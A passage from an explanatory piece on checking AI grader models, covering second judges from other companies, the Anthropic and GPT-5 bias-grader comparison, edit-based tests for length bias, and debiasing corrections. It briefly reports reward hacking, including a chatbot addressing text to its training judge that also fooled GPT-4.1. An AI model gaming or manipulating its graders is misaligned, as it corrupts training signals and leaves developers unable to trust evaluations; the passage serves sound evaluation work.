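The main drawback is that someone first has to write the tests or translate the problem into a formal language, and then look for ways a model could pass without doing the task.

### A judge from another company

A second judge from another company can show whether a verdict depends on one model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* took every agent and judge from the same family, so its experiments cannot separate the faults of language-model judges in general from the faults of that family. A model also labeled 39 of the paper's 54 sets of code, after it was calibrated against human experts who had scored the other 15.

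In Anthropic's check of its political-bias graders, Claude and GPT-5 each read pairs of answers to requests from opposing political sides and decided whether the model being tested had treated both sides equally. GPT-5 accepted some pairs that Claude marked as uneven. In some of these, one answer avoided the request. In others, both answers were helpful, but one argued with more depth, better evidence or a clearer structure.

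The two graders seem to have given different weight to parts of the same instructions, so neither was necessarily wrong. The comparison was useful because it showed that people had to decide whether even-handedness requires equally persuasive answers. Some of the disagreement may also be technical. Anthropic used the probabilities of the Claude grader's possible verdicts but had only GPT-5's written verdicts, so it could not set exactly the same threshold for both.

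Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they do not share. If two judges each miss 10 per cent of bad answers, and their errors are about as correlated as Kohli found between companies, the second catches just over half of the bad answers the first misses. Disagreement within a larger panel also cannot reveal errors that all its judges share.

A second judge is most useful if it is kept out of training. If its scores become part of the reward, the model can learn to exploit its faults too, and the developer loses the independent check. Even a judge that was not used in training may share a weakness with one that was. In one case, text that a chatbot addressed to the judge used in its training also fooled GPT-4.1.

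Running a second judge on 250 prompts costs little compared with having people read the cases where the judges disagree. A developer may also be reluctant to send an unreleased model's answers to a competitor.

### Comparing answers with and without a feature

A developer who suspects that a judge prefers a particular feature can test this most directly by changing only that feature in an answer and having the judge score it again. This removes most of the doubt left by OpenAI's comparison of different answers in the goblin case.

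The edits need to run in more than one direction. Soumik tested for length bias with 50 pairs in which a model had padded a short answer, from an average of 64 words to 178, without adding facts. In another 25 pairs, a program had cut a thorough answer to about 40 per cent of its length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both preferred the complete answer to the cut one every time, so those pairs alone would not have shown a difference between the two judges. On the padded pairs, Gemini clearly favoured the longer version, while Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one.

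If the judge gives numerical rewards, the average difference between the two versions is the bonus b in the formula for one round of training. The developer can therefore estimate, before training a model, how far a feature would spread. This requires no human labels, so the developer can use large samples. The standard error of a bias score can be as high as 0.14 with 50 pairs, which would hide a small bias, but it is at most 0.025 with 1,600 pairs.

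Once a developer has found a bias, they can subtract the resulting bonus from the reward, which stops it from entering training. They can also filter the feature out of the answers used to train a successor, which limits its passage to the next model. This is why OpenAI filtered its training data as well as removing the goblin reward. Both steps work only for a feature that someone has thought of and can detect, so they don't help with a blind spot, where no word or format marks the bad answers.

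Correcting for a feature can also make the verdicts worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on several sets of answers. It helped on LLMBar, where the human labels did not reflect the judge's preference for length. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the method found 58 per cent of the two best answers without the correction and 52 per cent with it. The reference ranking for Nectar came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail.

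The correction also made results worse on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored for quality. The human scores had a correlation of 0.79 with summary length. The longer summaries may have been better, or the people may have shared the judge's bias. More scores from the same people could not show which was true, because they would have the same correlation. A developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as whether people who read the longer summaries can answer more questions about the original article.
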